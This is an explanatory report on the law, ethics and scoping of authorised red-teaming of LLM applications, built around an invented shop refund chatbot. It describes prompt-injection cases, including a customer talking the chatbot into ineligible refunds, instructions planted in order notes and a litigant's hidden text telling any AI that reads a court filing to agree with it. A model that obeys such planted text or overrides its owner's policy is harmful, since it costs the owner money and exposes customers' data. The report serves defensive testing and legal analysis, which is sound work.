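# Authorised red-teaming of AI applications and offensive attacks: permission, scope, ethics and training

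## Authorised tests and attacks: what is tested and what the terms mean

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would, to find and report its failures. Companies now red-team LLM applications, which are products built around a large language model, such as customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and agents that send messages or run code. A red-teamer and a criminal may use the same techniques, so much of the field's law, ethics and daily procedure concerns how to tell the two apart.

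Suppose an online shop has a refund assistant on its website. Customers write to it in ordinary language, and it can look up orders and issue refunds. The shop allows refunds for thirty days, but someone whose order is sixty days old sends a few messages and the assistant issues the refund.

Suppose the shop has hired this person as a tester. She uses an account the shop created for her and a dummy order, so nobody loses money. A scope document lists what she may touch and when. Once the refund goes through, she stops, notes how many of her attempts worked, and sends the shop a description of the failure with a proposed fix.

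Now suppose he is a fraudster. He sends the same messages from an account in a stolen name, keeps the money, repeats the trick on forty more orders and sells the method to others. The assistant receives identical text and issues the same refund in both cases, so a reader of the transcripts could not tell which was the crime. The cases differ in what the shop had permitted, where he stopped and what he did with the result.

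The scenario is invented, but *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes a real case much like it, in which someone tricked a car dealership's chatbot into selling them a car for $1. The exchange alone does not show whether this was a prank, an attempted theft or a public-spirited test.

### The parts of an LLM application

The assistant that issues the refund is made up of several components. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes most AI systems as one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software. Different parties control different layers, which affects who can permit a test.

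| Part | What it does in the refund assistant | Who usually controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Produces the replies and the requests to use a tool | The model provider, which sells access to the shop |
| System instructions | Text placed ahead of every conversation, including the refund policy | The shop |
| Retrieved documents | Order notes, help pages and emails that software adds to the model's input | The shop, though customers and suppliers wrote some of them |
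| Tools | Connections that look up orders and trigger payments | The shop and its payment company |
| Filters | Checks that block forbidden text on the way in or out | The shop, the model provider or both |
| User accounts | Logins that tie a conversation to one customer's orders | The shop, which holds customers' personal data in them |

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) compares the system instructions to the core logic of a conventional program and the model to a general-purpose engine that runs it. The comparison is useful but imperfect. Conventional code that checks an order date gives the same answer every time, but system instructions are prose that the model processes together with whatever the customer types.

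*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the root of the problem is that a model has no internal division between instructions and data. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Vendors publish rankings of how much authority each source of text should have. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, these rankings give full authority to the provider's own instructions, high authority to the application developer's, and none to retrieved documents, uploaded files and tool outputs. But the rankings only describe how vendors want a model to behave. David C says that training a model to favour instructions, or marking which text is data, makes an attack harder but doesn't create a real boundary.

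Prompt injection is text that makes an LLM application follow an attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce what its safety rules are meant to prevent. *SoK* notes that prompt injection is defined by how the attack works and a jailbreak by its goal and target, so one message can be both. The refund messages are an injection if they displace the shop's policy, but they need not be a jailbreak, since no model provider forbids the words "refund approved". If the customer merely lies about the delivery date, that is fraud and neither term applies, though a red team would still want to find it. *DecipherGuard* (2025), a paper on defences, uses "jailbreak" more loosely for any prompt designed to get past a model's filters or internal restrictions.

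Security practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running in the list of LLM risks that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published in August 2026. Recorded incidents are still relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), so the ranking reflects expert judgement about exposure more than a count of losses.

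David C argues that if a model's output can trigger a payment, the owner should assume the worst case, that an attacker has direct access to the payment tool. He recommends safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do, whatever the model produces. In the shop's case, the payment tool could check the order date against the thirty-day limit and decline late requests. A tester who looked only at the model would report that persuasive messages got it to approve the payment, and would miss that the payment tool made the payment without checking anything. Sinha and colleagues make the more general point that safe components can combine into a vulnerable system, and that proper controls can make a system secure even if its components are not.

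### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

People use "offensive AI" to mean either attacking an AI system, as the refund fraudster does, or using an AI system to attack something else, which may be a server with no AI in it. "AI red-teaming" has the same ambiguity. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025), a literature review, notes that large technology companies use red-teaming to expose weaknesses in their own systems, then discusses using AI to plan and automate attacks.

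An attack can target an AI system, use one, or do both. A person typing by hand to the refund assistant attacks an AI system without using one. A tester who has a second model write and send ten thousand variants of the message does both. A security team that sets a coding agent to search a payroll server for flaws uses AI against a conventional target. Any of these can be an authorised test or a crime. Sinha and colleagues point to real attackers who already use AI to help with or automate parts of their work.

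Other tests measure how well an AI can attack. A developer may give a new model practice systems to break into and record how far it gets, to learn how dangerous the model would be if misused. The AI is then both the subject of the test and the attacker, and the owner of whatever it attacks also has an interest in the test.

The distinction affects whose agreement matters. An attack on the refund assistant concerns the shop and the companies whose services the shop has built on. An attack that uses a powerful model concerns the target's owner and the model's supplier, which has to decide who it is willing to let use the model for attacks.

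### How "red team" came to cover biased and false output

Red-teaming began in the military, but accounts of why it is called "red" differ. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to the Cold War, when the presumed enemy was the Soviet Union. Both may be right, since the enemy's pieces could have been red long before a group of people was called a red team. The US military was formally using the term by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024).

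Computer security then adopted the practice. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency began using independent evaluators in the 1980s to simulate attacks on classified systems. Companies later hired "tiger teams" for similar work. The aim was to break in, but within limits. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes deliberate attacks on an organisation's own systems and practices, with restrictions "to prevent lasting damage", and proposes extending the method to AI.

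When companies did extend it, what counted as a failure changed. Red teams still looked for stolen data and hijacked systems, but they also began to provoke models into hateful, pornographic or biased answers before a user could. Gillespie and colleagues describe how Anthropic engaged several hundred crowdworkers with no special training and told them to "make the AI behave badly". In 2023 more than 2,000 volunteers, some of them novices and children, tried to draw harmful content from leading models at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Ordinary errors also came to count as failures. Gillespie and colleagues mention the Air Canada case of 2024, in which the airline was held liable for a false statement its customer-support chatbot made without any attack.

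The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023, since rescinded) defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The flaws it listed included "harmful or discriminatory outputs" and unforeseen undesirable behaviour. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* observes that this definition goes well beyond security and does not strictly require anyone to play the adversary. By contrast, Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, defines red-teaming as evaluating, from an attacker's perspective, how well the measures against risk work.

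OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) uses a still broader definition, which covers gaps in user safety, operator security, the trust of users and partners, and performance. It applies to the model and every application layer connected to it. By this definition, the refund assistant fails a red-team test if it pays out wrongly, insults a customer, treats customers with foreign names worse or invents a returns policy.

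Because of this breadth, people can no longer tell from the name what a particular exercise covers or aims to find. A tester can establish as fact whether they reached the customer database, but judging whether an answer is harmful depends on somebody's values, and Gillespie and colleagues complain that companies seldom explain how they decide. Feffer and colleagues examined six public cases and found that the goals ranged from specific national-security risks to "harmful" behaviour in general. Vague goals did not reliably produce broad testing, because some testers with little time kept returning to whichever kind of bad output was easiest to obtain. OWASP advises everyone involved to agree on the scope and objectives of each exercise.

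Majumdar and colleagues make nearly the opposite criticism, that the practice has become too narrow because testers concentrate on the model and neglect the surrounding system, the people who use it and the decisions that led to it. The two criticisms are compatible, because the list of possible failures has grown while testing has often narrowed to a model and a text box.

The term "red team" has also loosened and no longer always implies permission. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a red team in security as a group "authorized to emulate" an attack, but also uses the term for outsiders who test released AI systems with or without the company's explicit consent.

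### Red-teaming, penetration tests and benchmarks

A penetration test is an agreed attempt to break into a defined set of computer systems to find weaknesses. For the shop, that might mean its web server, login page and payment connection. A red team starts with an adversary and a goal, such as a fraudster who wants money, and looks for any permitted way to reach that goal, whether through a flaw in the login page or a persuasive message. Feffer and colleagues report a similar contrast from the security literature, but Longpre and colleagues describe AI red-teaming as penetration testing for a broader set of flaws, so the distinction is not firm.

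AI red-teaming and conventional red-teaming have so far had little contact. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones. All of the AI papers recorded an attack on an AI component, while none of the conventional papers did. However, the AI papers reported no pre-engagement stage, when the parties to a security test agree on its terms. Research papers may leave out routine paperwork, so this is weak evidence about commercial practice. But it suggests that people who learned AI red-teaming from the research literature encountered the techniques without the procedure that makes them an agreed test.

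A benchmark evaluation runs a fixed set of inputs through a system and scores the outputs by a fixed rule, so that results are comparable across systems. The shop could keep 500 requests for ineligible refunds and count how many the assistant grants after each update. NVIDIA, the chip maker, points out that a low score shows that weaknesses exist, but a perfect score does not show that a model is secure, because developers can patch against public test prompts or train on them. Red-teamers look for weaknesses that the benchmark does not yet cover.

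Red-team tests need some of a benchmark's discipline, because a model can answer the same message differently on different occasions. OWASP therefore asks for statistically rigorous testing instead of a simple pass or fail. "The assistant refunded an ineligible order" is a weaker finding than "it did so in 11 of 50 attempts, from a new account each time".

### Permission, good faith or verified access

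None of these definitions covers when a test is legitimate. People give three answers to that question, and the answers lead to different conclusions about a case that falls between the two at the start of the shop's story. A student whom nobody hired persuades the refund assistant to grant an ineligible refund on her own order, returns the money the same day, and writes to the shop to explain the fault.

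If the owner's permission separates a test from an attack, as it largely does in computer-misuse law, what she did counts as an attack, however well she behaved afterwards.

If good faith is enough to distinguish a test from an attack, the tester has a strong case. Longpre and colleagues quote the US Department of Justice's 2022 definition of good-faith security research and extend it to AI safety research. The definition requires the tester to access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, to do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and to use what she learns primarily to promote security or safety. It does not mention the owner's consent.

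The remaining answer, verified access, applies before anyone sends a message and makes the use of powerful tools depend on who is asking. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because it could find and exploit software flaws. Such a restriction changes nothing for a student with a keyboard and one old order, but it would matter a lot if she wanted a model of that kind to search the shop's payment system for flaws.

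## The case that the owner's permission draws the line

Anyone who thinks the owner's permission separates a test from an attack must say that the student who returned the refund and reported the fault did something wrong. They can accept that she meant well but argue that the shop couldn't have known this when her messages arrived, and that it needs a rule it can apply at that moment.

Anyone can check for permission before a test begins. The shop either signed a document naming the tester's account or it didn't, and a bank or a police officer can read that document later. Evidence of motive mostly turns up after the act, and much of it comes from the person under suspicion. In a Connecticut lawsuit in 2026, a litigant hid tiny white text in two court filings, telling any AI model that read them to agree with the filing. The litigant called this an "audit" of whether the court was using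 AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*, but the court found a malicious purpose. Perhaps the litigant believed it was an audit, but nobody had agreed to one. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes the ruling as apparently the first US decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court, though it concerned the duties of litigants and not hacking law.

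The owner also pays when a test goes wrong, and pays to find out whether it was a test. If a shop knows about a test in advance, it can set up dummy orders, warn its fraud staff and have someone ready to reverse payments. Otherwise it has to treat forty strange refunds as theft. Unwanted visitors can be expensive even if they steal nothing. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser assistant shops on Amazon's website for its users. The trial court found essentially undisputed evidence that Amazon had spent well over $5,000 in response, partly on staff time to build tools to block the assistant. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit appeals court later overturned the order Amazon had won, but on other grounds.

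A written limit protects the tester too. If the assistant refunds a real customer's order during an agreed test, the tester can show what the shop allowed and argue that she kept to it, whereas the student has only her own word.

### What US law counts as unauthorised

The central offence in the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), depends on permission. A person commits it by obtaining information from a computer that they intentionally entered without permission, or on which they exceeded their authorised access. The statute covers at least every computer connected to the internet, and penalties range from a fine to ten years in prison. A company that loses $5,000 or more in a year because of a violation can also sue.

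For years courts disagreed about how far an owner's rules determined whether someone had exceeded authorised access. Many held that any breach of a website's terms was enough, which turned a criminal statute into what *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls a "super-charged civil tort claim".

The Supreme Court narrowed the offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate for an acquaintance in return for about $5,000. The request was an FBI sting. He used his patrol-car computer and his own valid login, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. A jury convicted him, and the Court reversed the conviction six to three.

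Much of the argument was about the word "so". Under the statute, someone exceeds authorised access by using permitted access to obtain information they are "not entitled so to obtain". The government read "so" as covering any explicit limit on the circumstances in which a person may obtain the information. The majority read it as referring to the one method in the definition, using a computer that the person may access. On the majority's reading, an employee commits an offence under this clause by opening Folder X, which is off limits, but not by opening Folder Y, which the employee is allowed into, for a forbidden reason. The Court described this as a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, in which a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area within it. It added that, on the government's reading, any employee who sent a personal email from a computer meant only for business would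 be a criminal.

The three dissenting justices were closer to the everyday idea of permission. They relied on the rule in property law that a right to use someone else's property depends on the circumstances. The department had lent Van Buren its database for one purpose and he used it for another. The majority rejected this argument, so the offence protects an owner's control over who enters which parts of a system far more than control over why they do it. The CFAA therefore gives limited help to an owner who lets people use a system but forbids them to test it.

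It is unclear how much the decision helps, because in footnote 8 the Court declined to say whether only technical barriers can close a gate or whether contracts and policies can too. A password on the shop's staff database is a gate on either view, but a line in the website's terms forbidding security tests is one only if contracts count. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that the company Power Ventures broke the CFAA by continuing to have messages sent on Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. That suggests a direct refusal may carry more weight than a general clause in the terms, but the case predates *Van Buren*, and how far it still applies is uncertain.

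### The UK offences

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes the absence of the owner's consent part of the offence of unauthorised access to computer material. Under section 1, a person commits this offence if they make a computer perform a function in order to reach a program or data, knowing that they have no authority to do so, even if they fail to reach it.

Section 17 defines access as unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access of that kind and has no consent to it from someone who is. The consent must cover the kind of access in question, so a customer whom the shop lets look up her own order doesn't have consent to look up a stranger's. Section 17 also treats running a program as a form of access, which matters for a chatbot that can start a payment.

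Section 3A covers making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in computer offences. An article can be a program or data in electronic form, so a file of working injection prompts might be one. Writing such a file is an offence if the writer intends it for use in a computer crime, and supplying it can be an offence if the supplier believes such use is likely. A tester who writes prompts for an agreed test has no such intention. If she later sells the file to strangers, she may commit the offence despite the shop's signed permission if she believes the buyers are likely to use it in a computer crime. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) reports that the government promised in December 2025 to amend the Act to protect security professionals.

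### Can a message to a public chatbot be unauthorised access?

The shop put a text box on its website and invited people to type in it, so a customer who does so is using it with permission. It is harder to say whether something she types can give her access the shop hasn't permitted, and the answer depends largely on what the message produces. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) calls the CFAA's application to adversarial attacks on AI a significant open question.

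In the first case, the model produces only bad text, such as an insult or instructions for making malware. Ido Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, believes that causing this can be a crime. (He uses "prompt injection" mostly for what this report calls jailbreaks.) *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) argues that a model's content restrictions are code that limits what users may have, so someone who deliberately gets round them passes a closed gate. In his view, the user obtains information even if the model composes the text on the spot instead of fetching it from storage. He compares the technique to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form to reach records they shouldn't see, and which the legal scholar Orin Kerr regards as unauthorised and illegal. *Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025) develops the argument at length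 but would have prosecutors pursue only a limited set of dangerous cases.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* takes the opposite view. It argues that after *Van Buren*, misusing a site you may lawfully enter doesn't violate the CFAA, and that getting round a filter "sounds like misuse, not obtaining access to a new area".

The second view looks stronger for bad text. The same model produces both the permitted and the forbidden replies, so it is hard to identify anything like a folder that the user was barred from and then entered. Kilovaty himself raises Kerr's distinction between a "real barrier" and a "speed bump", and admits that it is difficult to apply to generative AI. David C points out that a model has no real boundary between instructions and data, which weakens both the claim of a barrier and the comparison with SQL injection. Under the rule of lenity,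 American courts also resolve true ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The Ninth Circuit relied partly on that rule in Amazon's case when it declined to adopt a "novel interpretation" of the CFAA.

The case for liability is much stronger if the customer persuades the assistant to show her another customer's orders. That resembles Folder X, because her login doesn't extend to those records. She could reply that the assistant opened the gate itself, using the shop's credentials, and gave her what she asked for. Whether this defence works may depend on how the shop built the lookup tool. If the tool checks which account the request comes from and she found a way to defeat the check, she got past a technical barrier. If the tool returns any order to anyone, and the only safeguard is a sentence in the system instructions telling the model not to share other customers' orders,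 a court would face a situation that footnote 8 doesn't cover. That sentence is neither a technical barrier in the usual sense nor a contract with the customer, since she has probably never seen it.

A refund is different because the customer wants the assistant to act and may obtain no secret information. Another part of the CFAA may matter more. It covers anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a report based on an expert workshop, notes that many attacks on AI may need no unauthorised access, but that this provision could still apply because "damage" includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. A message that got an agent to delete the shop's backups would easily count as damage. A wrongful refund is a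 less clear case. The shop might argue that the refund impaired the integrity of its accounts, and the customer might answer that the accounts accurately record a payment the shop made. Someone who lies to get the money could also be prosecuted under ordinary fraud law.

The attacker may also never access the assistant directly. In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the assistant will later read. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article in the *Cornell Policy Review*, points out that this attacker passes through no gate, because they write in their own document and the agent reads it with valid credentials. Khanna doubts that the damage provision clearly covers this. Plain English might not count as a "program, information, code, or command", and the agent's own decisions come between the planted text and the harm. The first doubt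 seems weak, because "information" is a broad word. The second is more serious, and Khanna proposes that lawmakers amend the CFAA to cover authorised systems that an attacker turns against their users' aims.

US courts have decided very little of this so far. Litigation by OpenEvidence, which runs an AI medical search service, has brought them closest to a ruling. In February 2025 it sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence accused Pathway of impersonating a medical provider in Florida to get past a restriction on non-medical use, and of making "dozens" of prompt-injection attacks to learn how the service worked. OpenEvidence dropped the suit after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway, but it planned to press the same allegations against Doximity, according to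 Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025).

A federal judge in Massachusetts has since let OpenEvidence's claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment against Doximity go ahead, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access* reports. He did not find that anyone had hacked anything. The suit was on hold for mediation when Bush and Gray described it in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, so it may end in a settlement. Even a judgment might leave the main question open, because the court could rely solely on the alleged impersonation, which is an old way of getting around access restrictions.

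The Ninth Circuit's Amazon ruling matters to anyone who tests with AI, although it did not concern prompt injection. The court held that the CFAA covers access by a person, that Perplexity's assistant was a tool, and that, on the evidence so far, the user accessed Amazon's computers with the tool's help. By that reasoning, a tester who directs an attacking agent at a website is the person most likely to count as accessing it, so she is the one who needs permission. The ruling came early in the case, and the judges limited it to the facts before them. They left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself accessed the computers.

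### Liability without hacking

A person can stay clear of the CFAA and still face a lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. In September 2026 a judge let Reddit pursue claims that Anthropic breached its user agreement by collecting posts to train models. National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026) reports that the judge also allowed a claim of intentional interference, partly because Reddit alleged that Anthropic had continued after being told it lacked permission. Anthropic may still win, but the ruling is a warning to testers who assume that terms of service have no force when *Van Buren* rules out criminal liability.

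Trade-secret law may also apply when someone extracts an application's system instructions. Bush and Gray say that no court has definitively decided the point, but they think existing cases favour the owner. They cite a 1970 decision about people who photographed a half-built chemical plant from the air. Although the photographers flew in public airspace and did not trespass, the court held that they had used improper means because they fell below accepted standards of commercial conduct. The counterargument is that questioning a public chatbot is lawful reverse engineering. In the Pathway case, the defence also argued that the information was hardly secret if, as OpenEvidence itself alleged, any member of the public could easily get it by asking.

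Permission helps with both problems. A shop that agrees to the test can waive its own terms and permit the tester to see its secrets, but it cannot do this for anyone else's terms or secrets.

### Who can permit a test when the owner rents the parts

The shop can authorise testing of the parts of the refund assistant that it controls, such as its system instructions, test accounts and tool settings. It can't consent on behalf of the companies that supply the model, the servers and the payment service, and such consent would not count under section 17 of the UK Act.

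| What the tester wants to do | Whose agreement she needs |
| --- | --- |
| Argue for late refunds on dummy orders | The shop, within the model provider's terms |
| Get the model to break the provider's own safety rules | The shop and the model provider |
| Send enough requests to find out when the service fails | The shop, the model provider and the cloud host |
| Look for flaws in the payment company's servers | The payment company |

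Power Ventures had its users' permission to send messages through their Facebook accounts, and the court accepted that it could at first have taken this for permission to access Facebook's computers. After Facebook's letter, the users' consent no longer protected the company. The trial judge in Amazon's case reasoned the same way, finding that Perplexity had the account holders' permission but not Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit overturned the judge's order without deciding whose permission counts, because it held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all.

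When the shop authorises a tester to use its suppliers' systems, its position is much like that of those users who authorised Power Ventures to use Facebook. If the model provider forbids attempts to get past its safeguards, the shop's permission doesn't lift the ban. Breaking it might not be a crime, but the provider could suspend the shop's account, which would stop the real refund assistant as well as the test.

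Suppliers' terms may differ. A cloud host might let customers attack the servers they rent but forbid them to flood its network, while a model provider might judge the same test by the content of the prompts. A customer's permission to test may not extend to an outside firm it hires. The tester needs the terms in force on the dates of the test and the supplier's written clarification of any unclear terms.

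### When the owner says no

The main objection to the permission view is that it lets owners veto tests that could expose their own faults. A shop whose assistant leaks customers' orders has a strong reason to refuse an outsider who suspects the leak. Owners may also refuse for commercial reasons. Amazon, which launched its own AI agents in 2025, told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of Amazon's store. Amazon argued that Perplexity's assistant created security risks and a worse shopping experience, but the Ninth Circuit found its evidence on both points weak. In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, accepts that owners need legal power to fend off hostile attacks, but he expects them to "overclaim any legally backed prerogative they have".

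Defenders of the permission view reply that an owner who refuses a test is still responsible for the harm. Air Canada had to answer for what its chatbot told a customer. In 2003 the clothing company Guess settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, over its failure to protect customers from SQL injection. Khanna cites that settlement as a model and wants the law to hold companies that deploy agents to a similar duty of care. An owner who expects to pay for failures has a reason to let testers in. Owners can also permit everyone to test at once, through programmes that invite outsiders to look for flaws under published conditions.

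This reply works best when the loss falls on the owner or is easy to trace. The shop will notice if its assistant gives away money. But if the assistant refuses refunds more often to customers with foreign names, the shop may never notice or have to pay, because each customer sees only one refusal and has nothing to compare it with. Khanna's duty of care is still a proposal, so much of the liability that should balance the owner's legally enforceable veto in this area does not yet exist.

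Supporters of the permission view can accept all this and still deny that strangers should decide for themselves whether an owner was wrong to refuse. They could let a regulator order the test, with its permission replacing the owner's. The student would still need someone's agreement before sending her first message.

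## How a red-team test of an LLM application is scoped

If the shop agrees to a test of its refund assistant, it must tell the tester what she may attack, how far she may go and when she must stop. Both sides are safer if this is in writing before she sends her first message. The scope lists the systems, actions, data, accounts and times that the test includes or excludes. The rules of engagement cover how she conducts the test, such as whom she phones if something breaks. For a small test, both fit on one page.

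OWASP and Japan's AI Safety Institute have each published guidance on scoping red-team tests of LLM applications. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides a test into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, says that in the draft's planning phase, a team defines its objectives, brings together people with the right skills and sets the rules of engagement. In the persistence phase, the team tests whether an attack can outlast a single conversation, for instance by corrupting an agent's memory.

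The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* has fifteen steps, and the first five come before anyone designs an attack. Management approves the test, managers secure the budget and staff, and the red team then writes a plan, prepares the environment and confirms whom to notify if problems arise. The institute revised the guide in March 2025 after red-teaming an application that retrieves documents. The guide covers the arrangements around an attack in more detail than OWASP does, but OWASP has more on what to attack, including checklists that run from bias to remote code execution.

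### Purpose and feared harms

The shop should start with the losses it fears, because "test the chatbot" is too vague to guide anyone. OWASP recommends prioritising applications that face the public, handle sensitive data or trigger business actions, and the refund assistant does all three. The shop might worry most that the assistant will pay refunds it shouldn't, show one customer another's orders, or treat some customers worse than others. It has less reason to worry about model theft, which OWASP mentions as a concern for owners of custom models, because it rents its model.

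The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests identifying possible harms in a meeting of testers, technical staff and managers. The testers point out where an attack could start, the technical staff judge whether it would work and how far the damage would spread, and the managers estimate the harm to the business. In the institute's example, a model writes operating-system commands that another system runs. The testers warn that an attacker could get the model to write any command. The technical staff see that such a command could shut down or destroy the whole system, and the managers add lost sales, a damaged reputation and perhaps a shareholder lawsuit.

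Security staff working alone may list only harms that require an attacker. The institute considers it essential to cover toxic output, misinformation, fairness and privacy as well, though a system's owner can ask for less testing where little is at stake, such as privacy testing when the system handles no personal information. OWASP describes a test of a car manufacturer's Japanese chatbot in which the team asked about legal blood-alcohol limits in two languages. When they asked in English, the chatbot answered from the laws of English-speaking countries, so a driver in Japan could have been given the wrong limit without any attack.

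A short test can't give every harm equal attention. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that hires a red team. Lockpicks help the team test the building's security, but an employee who sees them may become suspicious, which spoils any attempt to talk a way in. The bank has to decide which test matters more. If the team's tools don't match the bank's priorities, the result can give it a false sense of security. The shop, whose main fear is wrongful payments, would make the same mistake if it bought a tool that sends thousands of prompts asking for abusive language.

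External requirements sometimes dictate part of the test's purpose to the owner. OWASP notes that regulations and standards often require broad testing. As a contractual example, it cites Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, which promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims and requires start-ups to red-team for security, copyright problems, content abuse and other harms.

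The shop also has to decide what counts as a failure. The assistant may write "I've refunded you" without calling the payment tool, or it may call the tool and have the request declined. Only a completed payment costs the shop money, though a false promise could still cause a dispute. The Japan AI Safety Institute asks teams to decide in advance how much proof they need. They can show that an attack is possible, gather evidence that it would probably work, or carry it out in full. For the refund assistant, it makes sense to carry the attack out in full, provided the test can't move real money.

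### Components and attackers

Next, the tester needs an inventory of what she is testing. The Japanese institute tells her to get system and network diagrams and trace how information flows into and out of the model. She should learn who supplies each component, which versions of plug-ins the owner uses, what privileges they have and what defences already exist. The possible harm depends heavily on how the application uses the model's output. If a person only reads a summary, a bad output may mislead them, but if another program runs the output as a database query, the same weakness could change or delete records.

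The inventory also shows what the tester won't be able to see. A shop that rents a model can usually only send it text and read the replies, which is called black-box testing. The provider may supply few logs and no training data, so the tester probably can't check whether that data contained personal information. She can examine the shop's own system instructions and tools from the inside, which is called white-box testing, and most real tests combine the two.

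OWASP sorts the work into four layers. This is how they might apply to the refund assistant:

| Layer | What OWASP includes in it | A question for the refund assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Bias, toxic output and resistance to attack in the model on its own | Does the model judge the same complaint differently when the customer's name changes? |
| Implementation | System instructions, filters and the documents that software retrieves for the model | Can a customer's message, or text planted in an order note, displace the thirty-day policy? |
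| System | Other components, their permissions and the supply chain | Does the payment tool check the order date itself? |
| Runtime | People and other automated systems that act on the output | Do staff approve a refund merely because the assistant recommended it? |

OWASP doesn't expect a team to test all four layers at once, or in sequence. A company choosing a model can start with the first layer and leave the others until it has built something. But a test of a working application that covers only the first layer will miss a lot. OWASP points to attacks on Microsoft's Copilot that researchers presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. Most exploited weak search permissions in the surrounding system to expose sensitive data, without relying on a flaw in the model.

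A threat model then sets out who might attack, what they know, what they can reach and what they want. For the shop, one likely attacker is a customer with an ordinary account who wants money. Another is an outsider, such as a delivery company that adds notes to orders, who could try indirect prompt injection. A third is an employee who can edit the system instructions and has much more access and probably a different motive.

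For each attacker, the Japan AI Safety Institute traces the attack through the application in order. It asks whether a malicious input can get past the checks before the model or reach the model through a document, whether the model will then produce the harmful output, and whether that output will get past the later checks and do damage. A team that answers these questions separately can tell the application's owner which defence failed, and may find that a later check caught what an earlier one missed.

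How much to tell the tester is a matter of judgement. A tester who knows nothing about the assistant is in the same position as an outside fraudster, but she may have two weeks where the fraudster has a year. If she spends half her time guessing the system instructions, the shop learns less about what an attacker could do after guessing them. For applications tied closely to business processes, OWASP thinks it may be more useful to give testers partial information, or to assume from the start that an attacker has already got in. The shop could therefore hand over the instructions and save several days, as long as the report records that it did.

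### Actions, accounts and the test environment

The scope should set the boundaries of the test and leave the methods open, rather than list every permitted message, because a tester has to react to what she sees. The Japanese institute describes prepared attacks as only a starting point and expects testers to change or add scenarios when a reply suggests a new weakness. For example, a tester might have permission to lie about test orders in any language, but not to touch a real customer's order by any method. If she discovers that the assistant can also issue gift vouchers, which nobody had mentioned, she should ask the shop to amend the scope before she tries to obtain one.

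Some limits come from suppliers, whose terms the shop can't waive. When a commercial service limits the number of requests, the institute advises testers to avoid flooding it or sending a single request that takes enough computation to exhaust its resources. Even without a crash, the shop could face a large bill, which OWASP calls a "denial of wallet". A team may also decide that a scenario is too dangerous or ethically wrong to carry out. The Japanese institute would still have the team describe a high-risk scenario in its report, so that the owner doesn't assume the risk was tested and found harmless.

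Test accounts should belong to invented people. If the shop creates two such customers, the tester can log in as one and try to get the other's orders, which would demonstrate a leak without exposing real customers. Orders aged 10, 30, 31 and 60 days let her test cases near the policy's cutoff as well as an obvious violation. To check for unequal treatment, she can give several customers identical orders and complaints and change only their names.

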